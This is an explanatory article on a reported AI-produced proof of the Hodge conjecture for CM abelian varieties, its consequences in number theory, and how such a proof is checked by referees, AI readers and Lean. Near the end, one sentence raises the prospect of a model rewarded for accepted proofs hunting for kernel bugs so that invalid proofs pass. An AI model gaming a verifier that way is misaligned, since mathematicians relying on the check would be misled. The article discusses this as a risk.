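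In September 2026, a month before the October release, the general CM case was still far from proved, and specialists were still working outwards from dimension four. André's reduction needs split Weil classes over CM fields of every degree and in every dimension, but Markman's argument covered only imaginary quadratic fields in dimensions four and six. Even when it settled a fourfold *A*, it didn't necessarily settle the powers *A* × *A*, *A* × *A* × *A* and so on, which can have Hodge classes that don't come from those of *A*. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026), which appeared that September, proves the Hodge conjecture for all powers of all CM fourfolds. It credits Floccari and Fu with the same result for powers of any fourfold of Weil type with discriminant one.

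There was a second way to state what was missing. Fumio Hazama had shown that if the Hodge conjecture holds for classes in *H*⁴ on CM abelian varieties of every dimension, it holds for all their Hodge classes. *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026), also from September, starts from this reduction. It shows that every Hodge class in *H*⁴ on such a variety has a multiple that comes from data built out of holomorphic functions. In *H*² the corresponding fact is enough, because holomorphic line bundles on a projective variety are algebraic, and a line bundle gives a divisor. The step from holomorphic to algebraic was missing in *H*⁴, and the paper gives a condition in group cohomology that would supply it.

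### The paper that OpenAI released

In September 2026, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported that the company was close to solving another prize problem after the Navier–Stokes equations. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* and 观点新媒体's *OpenAI据报接近攻克霍奇猜想 千禧年难题奖金100万美元* (2026) identified this problem as the full Hodge conjecture. But in October OpenAI released the theorem for CM abelian varieties, along with related papers.

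*Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), which matches OpenAI's preprints with papers by human mathematicians, gives the paper's title as "The rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties" and matches it with a 2002 paper by Milne on polarisations and Grothendieck's standard conjectures. The theorem is the one stated earlier, and it covers every codimension. *What the Machine Invented* reports that the LaTeX source is about 3,900 lines long. OpenAI withdrew a paper on eightfolds from the release, but the October proof does not cite it.

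The other result that OpenAI obtained outside its fixed procedure is a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, presented in a 199-page paper. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing, and the same is probably true of the Hodge proof. It is less clear whether OpenAI published a prompt or a summary of the model's attempts for the Hodge proof. OpenAI's announcement mentions ten such summaries without listing them. The survey refers to the model's summary in its entries on the Mahler conjectures and on a problem in plasma physics, but not in its entry on the Hodge paper, which suggests that this proof is not one of the ten. If so, readers have the finished proof but no record of how the model found it or which approaches it abandoned.

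The survey's entry, about a page long, is the most detailed guide to the argument so far. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University, who wrote the survey, had an AI system read each paper's source, pick out up to three devices and search for precedents. A later review compared the theorem statements and selected arguments with OpenAI's text but did not certify the proofs. The outline below therefore relies partly on one AI system's reading of another's proof. It gives the main devices but omits many of the steps between them.

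### Reduction to four sign functions

The proof begins, according to the survey, by reducing every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety to a relation of the form

*v*₁ + *v*₂ = *v*₃ + *v*₄

between "odd sign functions". The counting rule explains what such a relation means. Take an embedding *s* of the CM field. For each element *g* of the Galois group, write +1 if *g* carries *s* into the CM type Φ, and −1 if it doesn't. This list of signs is a function on the Galois group. It is odd because following *g* by complex conjugation reverses the sign. Replacing *s* by its complex conjugate also reverses every sign.

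A subset of four embeddings passes the test for a Hodge class when each of its conjugates has two elements in Φ. In other words, the four sign functions must add up to zero at every *g*. If we move two of them to the other side and replace those two embeddings by their conjugates, the minus signs disappear, and we get a relation of the kind above. For the all-plus subset in the worked example, the embeddings (1,+) and (2,+) end up on the left and (3,−) and (4,−) on the right:

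| Element of the Galois group | (1,+) | (2,+) | (3,−) | (4,−) | Left and right totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 and 2 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 and 0 |
| Flip all signs | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 and −2 |
| Swap 1 and 3, flip all signs | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 and 0 |

The other 44 elements of the group give equal totals too.

A Hodge class in higher degree leads to a longer relation, with *p* functions on each side. We write the functions on the left as the rows of a table, with one column for each *g*. We can then turn them into the functions on the right by changing two rows at a time without altering the column totals (the survey's "chains of two-row swaps"). This works because each column has the same number of plus signs on both sides, so only their positions differ. Each swap replaces two rows with two others that have the same sum,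 which is again a relation between four functions.

The intermediate rows need not be related to the original abelian variety. But every odd sign function is the CM type of some abelian variety, so each swap corresponds to a Hodge class in *H*⁴ on a product of four CM abelian varieties. Algebraic cycles on products can be composed much like functions. If each swap has a cycle, composing the cycles along the chain gives a cycle for the starting class. The survey calls this a "four-factor switch with algebraic contraction".

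According to the survey, OpenAI's paper presents the step as an incremental advance on Hazama's work, the reduction of André and Milne, and a recent paper by Gao and Ullmo, *Hodge cycles and quadratic relations between holomorphic periods on CM abelian varieties* (2025). Their paper is about periods, the numbers obtained by integrating the d*z*'s around closed loops. Hodge classes force algebraic relations between the periods of CM abelian varieties. Gao and Ullmo show that relations of degree two generate all the others once the variety is suitably enlarged. A relation of degree two between periods plays the same role as two sign functions balancing two others.

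### Surfaces from the complex ball

The harder task is to find a cycle for each four-term relation. The October proof gets its cycles from surfaces that have no obvious connection to abelian varieties. These surfaces come from the complex ball, which consists of the pairs (*z*₁, *z*₂) with |*z*₁|² + |*z*₂|² < 1. Gluing the ball along a suitable discrete group of its symmetries, much as one glues Cᵍ along a lattice to get a torus, gives a compact complex surface that can be defined by polynomial equations.

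Suppose such a surface *S* has a map to each of four CM abelian varieties. Together the maps send *S* into the product of the four varieties, and its image is an algebraic cycle, even if nobody writes down its equations. To test whether this cycle accounts for the Hodge class we want, we pull one coordinate differential back to *S* from each factor, take the complex conjugates of two of them, multiply all four and integrate over *S*. If the integral is not zero, the cycle's class has a nonzero part on the right line, and the symmetries of the four factors can separate that part from the rest.

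The survey's "surface criterion" appears to be of this kind, since the proof has to show that an integral of the form ∫ ξ ∧ ξ̄′ is nonzero, where ξ and ξ′ have type (2,0). The forms come from theta series, which are infinite sums over the vectors of a lattice. These series are closely related to the theta functions behind Lefschetz's theorem. In the 1980s, Stephen Kudla and John Millson connected theta series with cycles on quotients like these. Nicolas Bergeron, Millson and Colette Moeglin later used this connection to prove many cases of the Hodge conjecture for ball quotients of higher dimension. According to the survey, most of this part of the October proof extends their work.

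The survey calls the new ingredient "fixed-input variation". The construction of *S* uses a Hermitian form over a number field that has several embeddings in the complex numbers. At one embedding, the form has two positive directions and one negative, which produces the ball. At the others, the form is definite, meaning all its directions have the same sign. The proof keeps the ball and the arithmetic input to the theta series fixed, and varies only the complex structure at an embedding where the form is definite. The integral changes continuously, so if it starts out nonzero, it stays nonzero for small enough variations.

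Most of the choices passed on the way have irrational coordinates and don't correspond to CM abelian varieties. A principle called weak approximation supplies a usable one. In its simplest form, it lets one find a rational number that is as close as one likes to a given real number and also meets conditions on divisibility by chosen primes. For example, 17/12 is within 0.003 of √2, and its difference from 1 is 5/12, whose numerator is divisible by 5. In the October proof, the rational endpoint has the other pattern of signs that the four-term relation requires. The AI reading for the survey found no precedent for this step.

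This is the main departure from the earlier route. Deligne's and Markman's arguments also move through a family, but there a Hodge class or a sheaf has to persist throughout it. In the October proof, only one number has to stay away from zero, which is a much weaker condition and avoids the variational Hodge conjecture altogether. The drawback is that the cycles remain rather indirect. The proof establishes that the image of some surface carries the class, but seeing that surface inside Mumford's fourfold would still take a lot of work.

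### Maps to the right abelian varieties

So far the argument assumes that *S* has maps to the four prescribed CM abelian varieties. Every map from *S* to an abelian variety factors, up to translation, through the Albanese variety of *S*. The proof therefore has to find the four varieties, with the correct CM types, inside Albanese varieties.

It does so with Hecke operators, which are symmetries of a looser kind: they send a point of the space to a finite collection of points. For a suitable prime *q* the survey gives the relation

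*F*³ − *D*₁*F*² + *qD*₂*F* − *q*³*D*₃ = 0,

where the *D*'s appear to be Hecke operators and *F* the Frobenius map, which raises coordinates to the *q*th power. A well-known relation for modular curves, *F*² − *TF* + *q* = 0, has the same shape in degree two. An eigenvalue of *F* is an algebraic number, and the power of *q* that divides it tells us on which side of the CM type an embedding lies. Goro Shimura and Yutaka Taniyama discovered this link between divisibility and CM types in the 1950s. The October proof makes the translation with *p*-adic Hodge theory, the study of how Hodge types appear in number systems based on a prime.

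Number theorists would usually have found these maps through Jonathan Rogawski's book-length classification of automorphic forms on unitary groups in three variables. The October proof doesn't use it, so readers have one less long argument to trust. The proof still relies on much established theory, including Lefschetz's theorem, Mumford's geometric invariant theory, and work of Armand Borel and Harish-Chandra on arithmetic groups. The survey's overall verdict is "combination", meaning that the proof puts known ingredients together in a way that seems new.

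### The steps that need most care

The survey singles out the continuity claim in the fixed-input variation as a central step to check. Continuity keeps the integral nonzero only for small moves, because a quantity that starts nonzero can change gradually and still reach zero. The proof needs a rational endpoint that has the new sign pattern and is close enough for the integral to be nonzero there, and all the later steps depend on that endpoint.

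The survey also warns about sign conventions in the third part, where the normalisation of the Hecke operators, the behaviour of one distinguished line, and the formula relating divisibility to CM type must all agree. The theorem itself depends on these signs, so a mistake here would be more serious than in many papers, where it would be harmless and easy to repair. If one convention were reversed, the maps could lead to an abelian variety with the wrong CM type, and the surface would then carry a class for a different relation.

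Specialists have written very little about these steps. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* has only one sentence about the proof and doesn't discuss how it works, and Kim did not name any step as the difficult one. The difficulty may be spread across the proof, since a reader has to follow the combinatorics of CM types, then theta series on ball quotients, then *p*-adic Hodge theory. A specialist in one of these areas would often have to take the other two on trust.

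## What the theorem gives to number theorists, including Kim

Number theorists often study an equation by reducing it modulo a prime *p* and counting the solutions. The October theorem is about complex varieties, which have infinitely many points, but complex multiplication connects it to these counts.

Take the curve *y*² = *x*³ − *x* again, but with *x* and *y* in F₅, the whole numbers modulo 5. Trying every *x* gives seven solutions, and the point at infinity makes eight. We can also get this number from the Frobenius map *F*, which raises both coordinates to the fifth power. It fixes a point exactly when the coordinates lie in F₅, so the eight points are those that 1 − *F* sends to 0. On this curve *F* is multiplication by −1 + 2*i*, so 1 − *F* is multiplication by 2 − 2*i*. Multiplication by α sends |α|² points to each point, so the number sent to 0 is |2 − 2*i*|² = 8. Replacing −1 +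 2*i* with its square gives 32, the number of points over the field with 25 elements.

### The Tate conjecture

In higher dimensions, the Frobenius map *F* acts on cohomology. Over a finite field there are no loops to integrate around, so number theorists use ℓ-adic cohomology, whose coefficients come from a number system Q_ℓ based on a prime ℓ other than *p*. The cohomology groups have the same dimensions as before. On an abelian variety of dimension *g* over a field with *q* elements, *F* has 2*g* eigenvalues on *H*¹, each of absolute value √*q*. For the curve above, the eigenvalues are −1 + 2*i* and −1 − 2*i*.

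Let *r* stand for codimension, since *p* is now the prime. If the equations of a subvariety of codimension *r* have coefficients in the field with *q* elements, *F* multiplies its class by *q*ʳ. A Tate class is a class in *H*²ʳ that some power *F*ⁿ multiplies by *q*ⁿʳ. The Tate conjecture is that every Tate class is a linear combination of classes of subvarieties, with coefficients in Q_ℓ. Frobenius symmetry replaces Hodge type, and the hard part is again to show that the subvarieties exist.

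Counting also gives the dimension of the space of Tate classes in *H*²ʳ of an abelian variety. It is the number of ways to choose 2*r* of the 2*g* eigenvalues so that their product is *q*ʳ times a root of unity.

Let *C* be the curve above. The surface *C* × *C* has the eigenvalues −1 + 2*i* and −1 − 2*i*, each twice. Four of the six pairs contain one of each and have product 5. The other two have products −3 − 4*i* and −3 + 4*i*, which are not 5 times a root of unity. So the space of Tate classes in *H*² has dimension four, as does the space of Hodge classes on the complex surface.

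Modulo 3 the eigenvalues are *i*√3 and −*i*√3, and any two of them multiply to 3 or −3. All six pairs therefore give Tate classes, and two dimensions of these classes are not reductions of classes on the complex surface. The curve has more endomorphisms modulo 3 than over the complex numbers, and the extra ones supply the missing divisors. Tate proved the conjecture for divisors on abelian varieties over finite fields in 1966, but it remained open in general for higher codimensions.

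### Milne's implication

James Milne proved in 1999 that if the Hodge conjecture holds for all CM abelian varieties, the Tate conjecture holds for all abelian varieties over finite fields. Few complex abelian varieties have CM, but the conclusion needs no such restriction, because Tate showed that every abelian variety over a finite field has as many symmetries as its dimension allows. There, the Frobenius map *F* is an endomorphism.

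Milne's argument begins with a 1968 theorem of Taira Honda. By Honda's theorem, every abelian variety *A*₀ over the algebraic closure of F_*p*, the field that contains all the finite fields of characteristic *p*, is isogenous to the reduction of a CM abelian variety *A*. To get the reduction, we write equations for *A* with algebraic numbers as coefficients and reduce them modulo a prime above *p*. An isogeny is a surjective finite-to-one map that respects addition. It makes no difference to the Tate conjecture, so we may assume that *A*₀ is the reduction itself.

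Subvarieties of *A* reduce along with it. The ℓ-adic cohomology groups of *A* and *A*₀ are the same, and a cycle on *A* has the same class as its reduction on *A*₀. So if the Hodge conjecture holds for *A*, every Hodge class on *A* becomes the class of an algebraic cycle on *A*₀.

This doesn't yet give every Tate class, as the example modulo 3 shows. To get the rest, Milne compares groups of linear transformations of *H*¹. Each group consists of the transformations that fix a collection of classes on the variety and all its powers, so a larger collection gives a smaller group. *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* (Milne, 2022) defines three such groups for *A*. The Mumford–Tate group fixes the Hodge classes, the Lefschetz group fixes the products of divisors, and a group between them fixes the algebraic classes. Each group determines its collection, because it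 fixes no other classes.

The relevant group for *A*₀ comes from powers of *F* and fixes the Tate classes. Milne considered all CM abelian varieties together and showed that any transformation that fixes both the Hodge classes on *A* and the divisors on *A*₀ lies in this group. Both kinds of class are algebraic on *A*₀, the Hodge classes by the Hodge conjecture. A transformation that fixes all algebraic classes on *A*₀ therefore fixes all Tate classes, so every Tate class is algebraic.

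For the curve *C* modulo 3, we can do the comparison by hand. The transformations that fix the Hodge classes are those that multiply the d*z* line by a nonzero number *a* and the d*z̄* line by a nonzero number *b*. A divisor class counts as fixed if the transformation multiplies it by *ab*, the factor for the class of a point on *C*. The transformation multiplies the two extra divisor classes on *C* × *C* by *a*² and *b*², so fixing them forces *a* = *b* and leaves only the scalings. The Frobenius group also consists of scalings, because *F*² is multiplication by −3.

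The fourfold *A* with the two Weil classes behaves differently at different primes. Its CM field came from the polynomials *x*⁴ − 4*x*² − *x* + 1 and *x*² + 1. For about one prime *p* in 48, both polynomials have all their roots modulo *p*, and for another one in 48, only the quartic does.

| | Dimension in *H*² | Dimension in *H*⁴ | Part of *H*⁴ from products of divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge classes on the complex fourfold | 4 | 8 | 6 |
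| Tate classes, when both polynomials have all their roots modulo *p* | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Tate classes, when only the quartic has all its roots | 28 | 70 | 70 |

In the last row, every class is a Tate class, and Tate's theorem about divisors is enough. In the middle row, the eigenvalue test becomes the counting rule for Hodge classes. The two classes there that do not come from divisors are the reductions of the Weil classes, and they require a cycle on the complex fourfold.

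Markman's work supplies that cycle in dimension four, and Matt Broe used it in August 2026 to prove the Tate conjecture for all abelian fourfolds over finite fields. The October theorem does this in every dimension. It also settles the Tate conjecture for CM abelian varieties over number fields. Milne explains that, over number fields, the Hodge and Tate conjectures are equivalent for any abelian variety that satisfies the Mumford–Tate conjecture, which relates the Mumford–Tate group to the action of the Galois group. CM abelian varieties are known to satisfy it.

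The theorem is much less useful over other fields. An abelian variety over a function field, defined by equations whose coefficients are rational functions over a finite field, need not have CM, and Milne's argument doesn't apply. In *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds*, Broe and Ruofan Jiang complete the case of fourfolds over such fields by reducing it to Markman's results. They had to treat certain fourfolds separately because the natural counterpart of the Mumford–Tate conjecture is false for them.

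### The standard conjectures

Alexander Grothendieck formulated the standard conjectures in the 1960s as a basis for a theory of motives, which would explain why different cohomology theories give the same answers. The conjecture of Lefschetz type is a theorem for abelian varieties over finite fields, although the version for families that would imply the Hodge conjecture is unproved. The Hodge standard conjecture, which concerns the signs of intersection numbers, was still open for these varieties.

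On *C* × *C*, let *f*₁ be the class of *C* × {0} and *f*₂ the class of {0} × *C*. These curves meet once, so *f*₁·*f*₂ = 1. Each can be moved to a disjoint copy of itself, so *f*₁·*f*₁ = *f*₂·*f*₂ = 0. The sum *h* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ is a polarisation, with *h*·*h* = 2. The difference *d* = *f*₁ − *f*₂ satisfies *h*·*d* = 0 and *d*·*d* = −2. On any surface, a nonzero divisor class whose intersection number with a polarisation is 0 has negative self-intersection. The Hodge standard conjecture predicts a similar pattern of signs for algebraic cycles of every codimension.

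Over the complex numbers, one can prove this by integrating differential forms. Over a finite field there is nothing to integrate, so a proof has to get the signs another way. Intersection numbers do not change under reduction, so the classes that come from a CM variety keep their signs. The classes that exist only modulo *p* need a further argument, which Milne gave in 2002, again assuming the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. *What the Machine Invented* lists both of Milne's conclusions as consequences of the October proof, with the Hodge standard conjecture for abelian varieties in every characteristic.

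This is arguably the more striking consequence, because so little had been proved before. In 2022 Milne could name only one unconditional advance on the Hodge standard conjecture in more than fifty years, a paper by Giuseppe Ancona on abelian fourfolds. Milne also pointed out that a single abelian variety with the wrong signs would have refuted the Hodge conjecture.

### A conditional theorem before and after October

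Milne's result of 1999 is a conditional theorem, and it shows what happens to such a theorem when someone proves the condition.

| | Before the October proof | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | *If the Hodge conjecture holds for CM abelian varieties*, every Tate class on an abelian variety over a finite field is algebraic. | Every Tate class on an abelian variety over a finite field is algebraic. |
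| Lifting | Replace the variety with the reduction of a CM abelian variety *A*. | Unchanged |
| Cycles on *A* | **Assume** that every Hodge class on *A* and its powers comes from a cycle. | **Cite** the October proof. |
| Reduction | Reduce the cycles modulo *p*. | Unchanged |
| Remaining classes | Compare the symmetry groups. | Unchanged |

Milne doesn't have to rewrite anything, because the argument requires cycles to exist but doesn't depend on how they were found. Surfaces from the complex ball therefore work as well as any others. If the October proof turned out to have a gap, the theorem would go back to the middle column, but Milne's part would still be correct.

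A theorem that assumes the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties, or the variational Hodge conjecture, remains conditional unless someone shows that the CM case is enough.

### What people used instead of cycles

While the conjecture was open, people also looked for substitutes for algebraic cycles. In characteristic zero they usually used Deligne's absolute Hodge classes, which can be multiplied and carried along maps much as cycles can. These classes are enough to build a workable theory of motives for abelian varieties. In the 2022 paper, Milne uses "Hodge class" to mean an absolute Hodge class.

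Two algebraic cycles of complementary dimension, once moved so that they cross cleanly, meet in a whole number of points, and every cohomology theory gives the same number. The difficulty arises modulo *p*, when one cycle is replaced by the reduction of an absolute Hodge class on *A* and the other is a product of divisors that exist only on *A*₀. Each prime ℓ then gives an ℓ-adic number for their intersection. Unless the first class comes from an algebraic cycle, there is no obvious reason why these numbers should be rational or the same for different primes.

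In the 2000s, Milne introduced rational Tate classes to try to deal with this. He wanted to select, from the Tate classes on each variety over a finite field, a space with rational coefficients that behaves as the algebraic classes should and contains the reductions of the absolute Hodge classes. Milne proved that there is at most one good theory of this kind. Showing that one exists for abelian varieties requires knowing that the intersection numbers above are rational, which Milne could only conjecture. If the October proof is correct, the reductions are algebraic, the numbers are ordinary intersection numbers, and the rational Tate classes on abelian varieties are the algebraic classes.

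A similar problem arises with cohomology theories at *p* itself. A Hodge class on an abelian variety has a *p*-adic version and a version in terms of differential forms, which can be compared using *p*-adic Hodge theory. The two versions match automatically for the class of a cycle, but for other Hodge classes this needed a separate theorem, which Don Blasius published in 1994.

The 2022 paper also avoids the problem, by working with fewer varieties. It reworks the proofs of 1999 and 2002 so that they apply to one abelian variety at a time, provided the variety satisfies an extra condition on its symmetry groups. Together with what Markman had proved by then, this gave the Hodge, Tate and standard conjectures for certain products of an abelian threefold with CM elliptic curves. The October theorem makes much of that care unnecessary over finite fields. A number theorist who says that a proof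 removed technical difficulties probably means this sort of thing.

### Shimura varieties and Igusa stacks

Four of the eight papers on Kim's web page are about Shimura varieties. The newest dates from March 2026, half a year before the October release, so Kim did not have the new theorem when writing any of them.

A Shimura variety is a highly symmetric space. In the main examples, each of its points represents an abelian variety with some extra structure. The simplest examples are modular curves, whose points represent elliptic curves. Number theorists value these spaces for their cohomology, on which both the Galois group and the Hecke operators act. The Langlands programme predicts how the two actions correspond.

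In a Shimura variety of PEL type, the extra structure consists of a polarisation, some endomorphisms and some marked points of finite order. A polarisation comes from a divisor, and an endomorphism has a graph, so this structure is already algebraic. In the wider class of Hodge type, the structure can include Hodge classes of higher degree, which may not be known to be algebraic. Shimura varieties of abelian type form a still wider class and are closely related to those of Hodge type.

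An Igusa stack is associated with a Shimura variety and a prime *p*. Roughly, it classifies the abelian varieties only up to isogenies of *p*-power degree. The Hodge–Tate period map, defined on the Shimura variety, records a piece of *p*-adic linear algebra. By definition of the Igusa stack, a point of the *p*-adic Shimura variety amounts to a point of the stack together with a matching period, so number theorists can study the stack and the periods separately. According to *Intersection Cohomology of Igusa Stacks* (2026), the stacks connect Shimura varieties with a recent geometric form of the local Langlands programme, due to Laurent Fargues, Peter Scholze and Xinwen Zhu.

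In *Uniqueness and functoriality of Igusa stacks* (2025), Kim gave the first axiomatic definition of an Igusa stack. Earlier papers had constructed particular ones directly. Kim proved that a Shimura variety has at most one Igusa stack at a given prime, and that maps between Shimura varieties give maps between their Igusa stacks. Daniels and colleagues, including Kim, then used these results to construct Igusa stacks for all Shimura varieties of abelian type. As their main application, they showed that two constructions of the local Langlands correspondence, one by Fargues and Scholze and the other by James Arthur, Chung Pang Mok and others, agree for unitary and orthogonal groups after a standard simplification.

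Conditional theorems are common in this area. The application just mentioned relies on Arthur's work, which Daniels and colleagues describe as still conditional on the twisted weighted fundamental lemma. In *A geometric Jacquet-Langlands correspondence for Shimura varieties*, van Hoften and Sempliner (2026) conjecture that certain pairs of different Shimura varieties have matching Igusa stacks. Their first theorem assumes this and derives relations between the cohomology of the two varieties. They then prove the conjecture in many cases, some of which depend on another conjecture, for which Liang Xiao and Zhu have announced a proof. None of these conditions is the Hodge conjecture, so the October theorem doesn't remove them.

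### Where the theorem could help Kim

Kim has not said which work the October proof made easier, and the main theorems of the two Igusa stack papers described above do not assume the Hodge conjecture. Any link between Kim's research and the October theorem is therefore an inference, and the difficulties Kim had in mind may well come from work that is not yet public.

One plausible link is through the points of a Shimura variety modulo *p*. In 1987 Robert Langlands and Michael Rapoport conjectured a description of these points, sorted into isogeny classes. They modelled the description on motives over finite fields, and in some PEL cases they could derive it by assuming the Tate conjecture, the standard conjectures and the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. Mark Kisin later gave a long proof of a version for many Shimura varieties of abelian type without these assumptions. In the Hodge-type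 case, the points of the Igusa stack over the algebraic closure of F_*p* correspond to classes of abelian varieties under *p*-power isogenies, and Kim suggested in 2025 that the Langlands–Rapoport conjecture might be more natural in terms of these points.

Suppose Kim were working with such points on a Shimura variety of Hodge type. An abelian variety modulo *p* has no complex structure and so no Hodge classes of its own. The extra structure remains only as a collection of cohomology classes, one for each ℓ and one at *p*, and every construction has to keep them compatible. If the point lifts to a CM abelian variety, the Hodge classes there are algebraic by the October theorem, and one can reduce the cycles modulo *p*. This single collection of cycles can then replace all the separate classes. Kim would gain little for PEL type, since the structure was algebraic from the start.

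This would help only at points that have a suitable CM lift. Honda's theorem lifts the abelian variety up to isogeny, but the lift also has to carry the prescribed Hodge classes. Daniels and colleagues discuss the related problem of basic uniformisation, which describes one part of a Shimura variety modulo *p*, and identify a CM lifting result of this kind as the missing ingredient. The known result excludes ramified unitary groups, among others. The October theorem provides cycles on CM abelian varieties but does not produce the lifts. Daniels and colleagues report that Xu Shen and Peihang Wu have a forthcoming proof of basic uniformisation for every prime except 2.

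## Whether the proof is correct, and how that can be checked

A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before it, if the earlier theorems it relies on are true and apply, and if it ends with the statement it was meant to prove. A fatal mistake in the October proof would make the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties an open problem again, but would not show that the conjecture is false.

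Mathematicians apply this standard with some tolerance. Most published proofs skip steps that a specialist can fill in, and many contain slips that a specialist can fix. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, takes up tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating the classification into Lean in autumn 2026. The main worry with a long new proof is a mistake that nobody can repair.

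### Reading by specialists

Journal referees seldom verify every line of a paper. They test the argument on cases they know, concentrate on the steps where such arguments tend to fail, and send the author questions. This works well for a thirty-page paper in a single field, but much less well for very long arguments. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine, the first version had some problems, Helfgott believed he had fixed them, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification followed in November 2026.

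In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish in specialised fields without expert review. The people who set those problems had already solved them and could compare the model's arguments with their own, but nobody has another proof of the October theorem to compare.

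Refereeing the October proof would probably take a small team, because few people know all three of its areas equally well. OpenAI has not released the model that wrote it, so a referee who got stuck could only ask a different model what a step means.

### Checking by AI models

A reader can also ask an AI model to look for gaps in a proof, which is quick even for very long texts. In November 2026 the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that was meant to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

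A model's report on the proof is most useful when it identifies an error. If a model points to a false step on page 612, a mathematician can judge the objection without reading the rest of the proof. If the model finds no errors, that is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because the model may have missed a false step or made the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Asking several models to reconstruct the argument in detail could lower this risk, but the result would still be an opinion about the proof.

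The survey *What the Machine Invented* used an AI's reading of the October proof to find new ideas and their precedents. It listed some steps that need care but did not certify any of them.

### What Lean checks

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains. In principle a person could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Here is the theorem about odd numbers in Lean, with its proof:

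```
import Mathlib

def IsOdd (n : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_mul_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) :
    IsOdd (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨2 * a * b + a + b, by rw [ha, hb]; ring⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers have formalised and reviewed. The second defines a whole number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The next part is the theorem that if *m* and *n* are odd, so is their product. Everything after `by` is the proof. It writes *m* as 2*a* + 1 and *n* as 2*b* + 1, gives 2*ab* + *a* + *b* as the *k* for the product, and uses `ring`, a program that proves identities, for the algebra.

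Lean first expands these lines into a raw proof, a single long expression that records every inference, including the ones that `ring` found. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks each inference. It accepts only those that follow, by one of a fixed list of rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If any inference fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

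The kernel checks the raw proof in the same way no matter who or what produced it. If `ring` had a bug, or an AI model had written nonsense, the kernel would reject the proof. So nobody has to read the last three lines to know that they work. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms.

### What Lean leaves to people

People still have to read the definition and the statement, because the kernel doesn't check that `IsOdd` matches what mathematicians mean by "odd". If someone typed `n = k + 1` by mistake, every whole number would count as odd. Lean would still accept a valid proof that the product of two "odd" numbers is "odd", but the theorem would be worthless.

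Real mistakes are harder to spot. An example on the Lean website defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. Without "greater than 1", the definition would make 1 prime, because no number above 1 is smaller than 1. *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, includes six flawed test files. One treats 1 as prime, and the other five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All six build without an error message. Two rely on an extra axiom or a placeholder, which Lean reveals when it lists a theorem's axioms. Another bypasses the kernel, and running the kernel again exposes it. The remaining three have misleading definitions or types. They pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel written in another programming language, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the problem.

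In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before trusting Lean code, especially if an AI model wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because its number type includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

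An error like that is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so any attempt to prove it would fail. The dangerous errors make a statement easier to prove than it should be. Suppose someone formalised the October theorem but made a mistake in defining "CM abelian variety", so that no object satisfied the definition. Every claim about such varieties would then be true because there would be no counterexamples, and the proof would take a line or two.

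Such a slip could occur in many places in a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture. Mathlib does not yet contain everything needed to state it, such as the map that sends an algebraic cycle to its cohomology class. Buzzard reports that a statement proposed in November 2026 for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Someone has to read much of this code before a Lean proof of the conjecture, or of a special case, can give much assurance.

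A completed proof can be evidence that the definitions are right. The statement of the classification that Axiom proved imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and he considered the proof the best evidence for them. If the code defined the largest sporadic group wrongly, for instance, the real one would usually be missing from the list of groups, and the classification would then be false and impossible to prove. A proof is not evidence against a definition being too broad, because a list with extra groups still contains every group it should.

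The second question is whether the code compiles, which can be difficult to check for large projects. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, isolated from the rest of the computer in case the code did damage, and soon ran out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent for the purpose.

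The other two questions are whether the code proves the intended statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. Such bugs are rare, but Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. AI models make these bugs more worrying, since a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might search for a way to get an invalid one accepted.

### Certificates and errors in the October release

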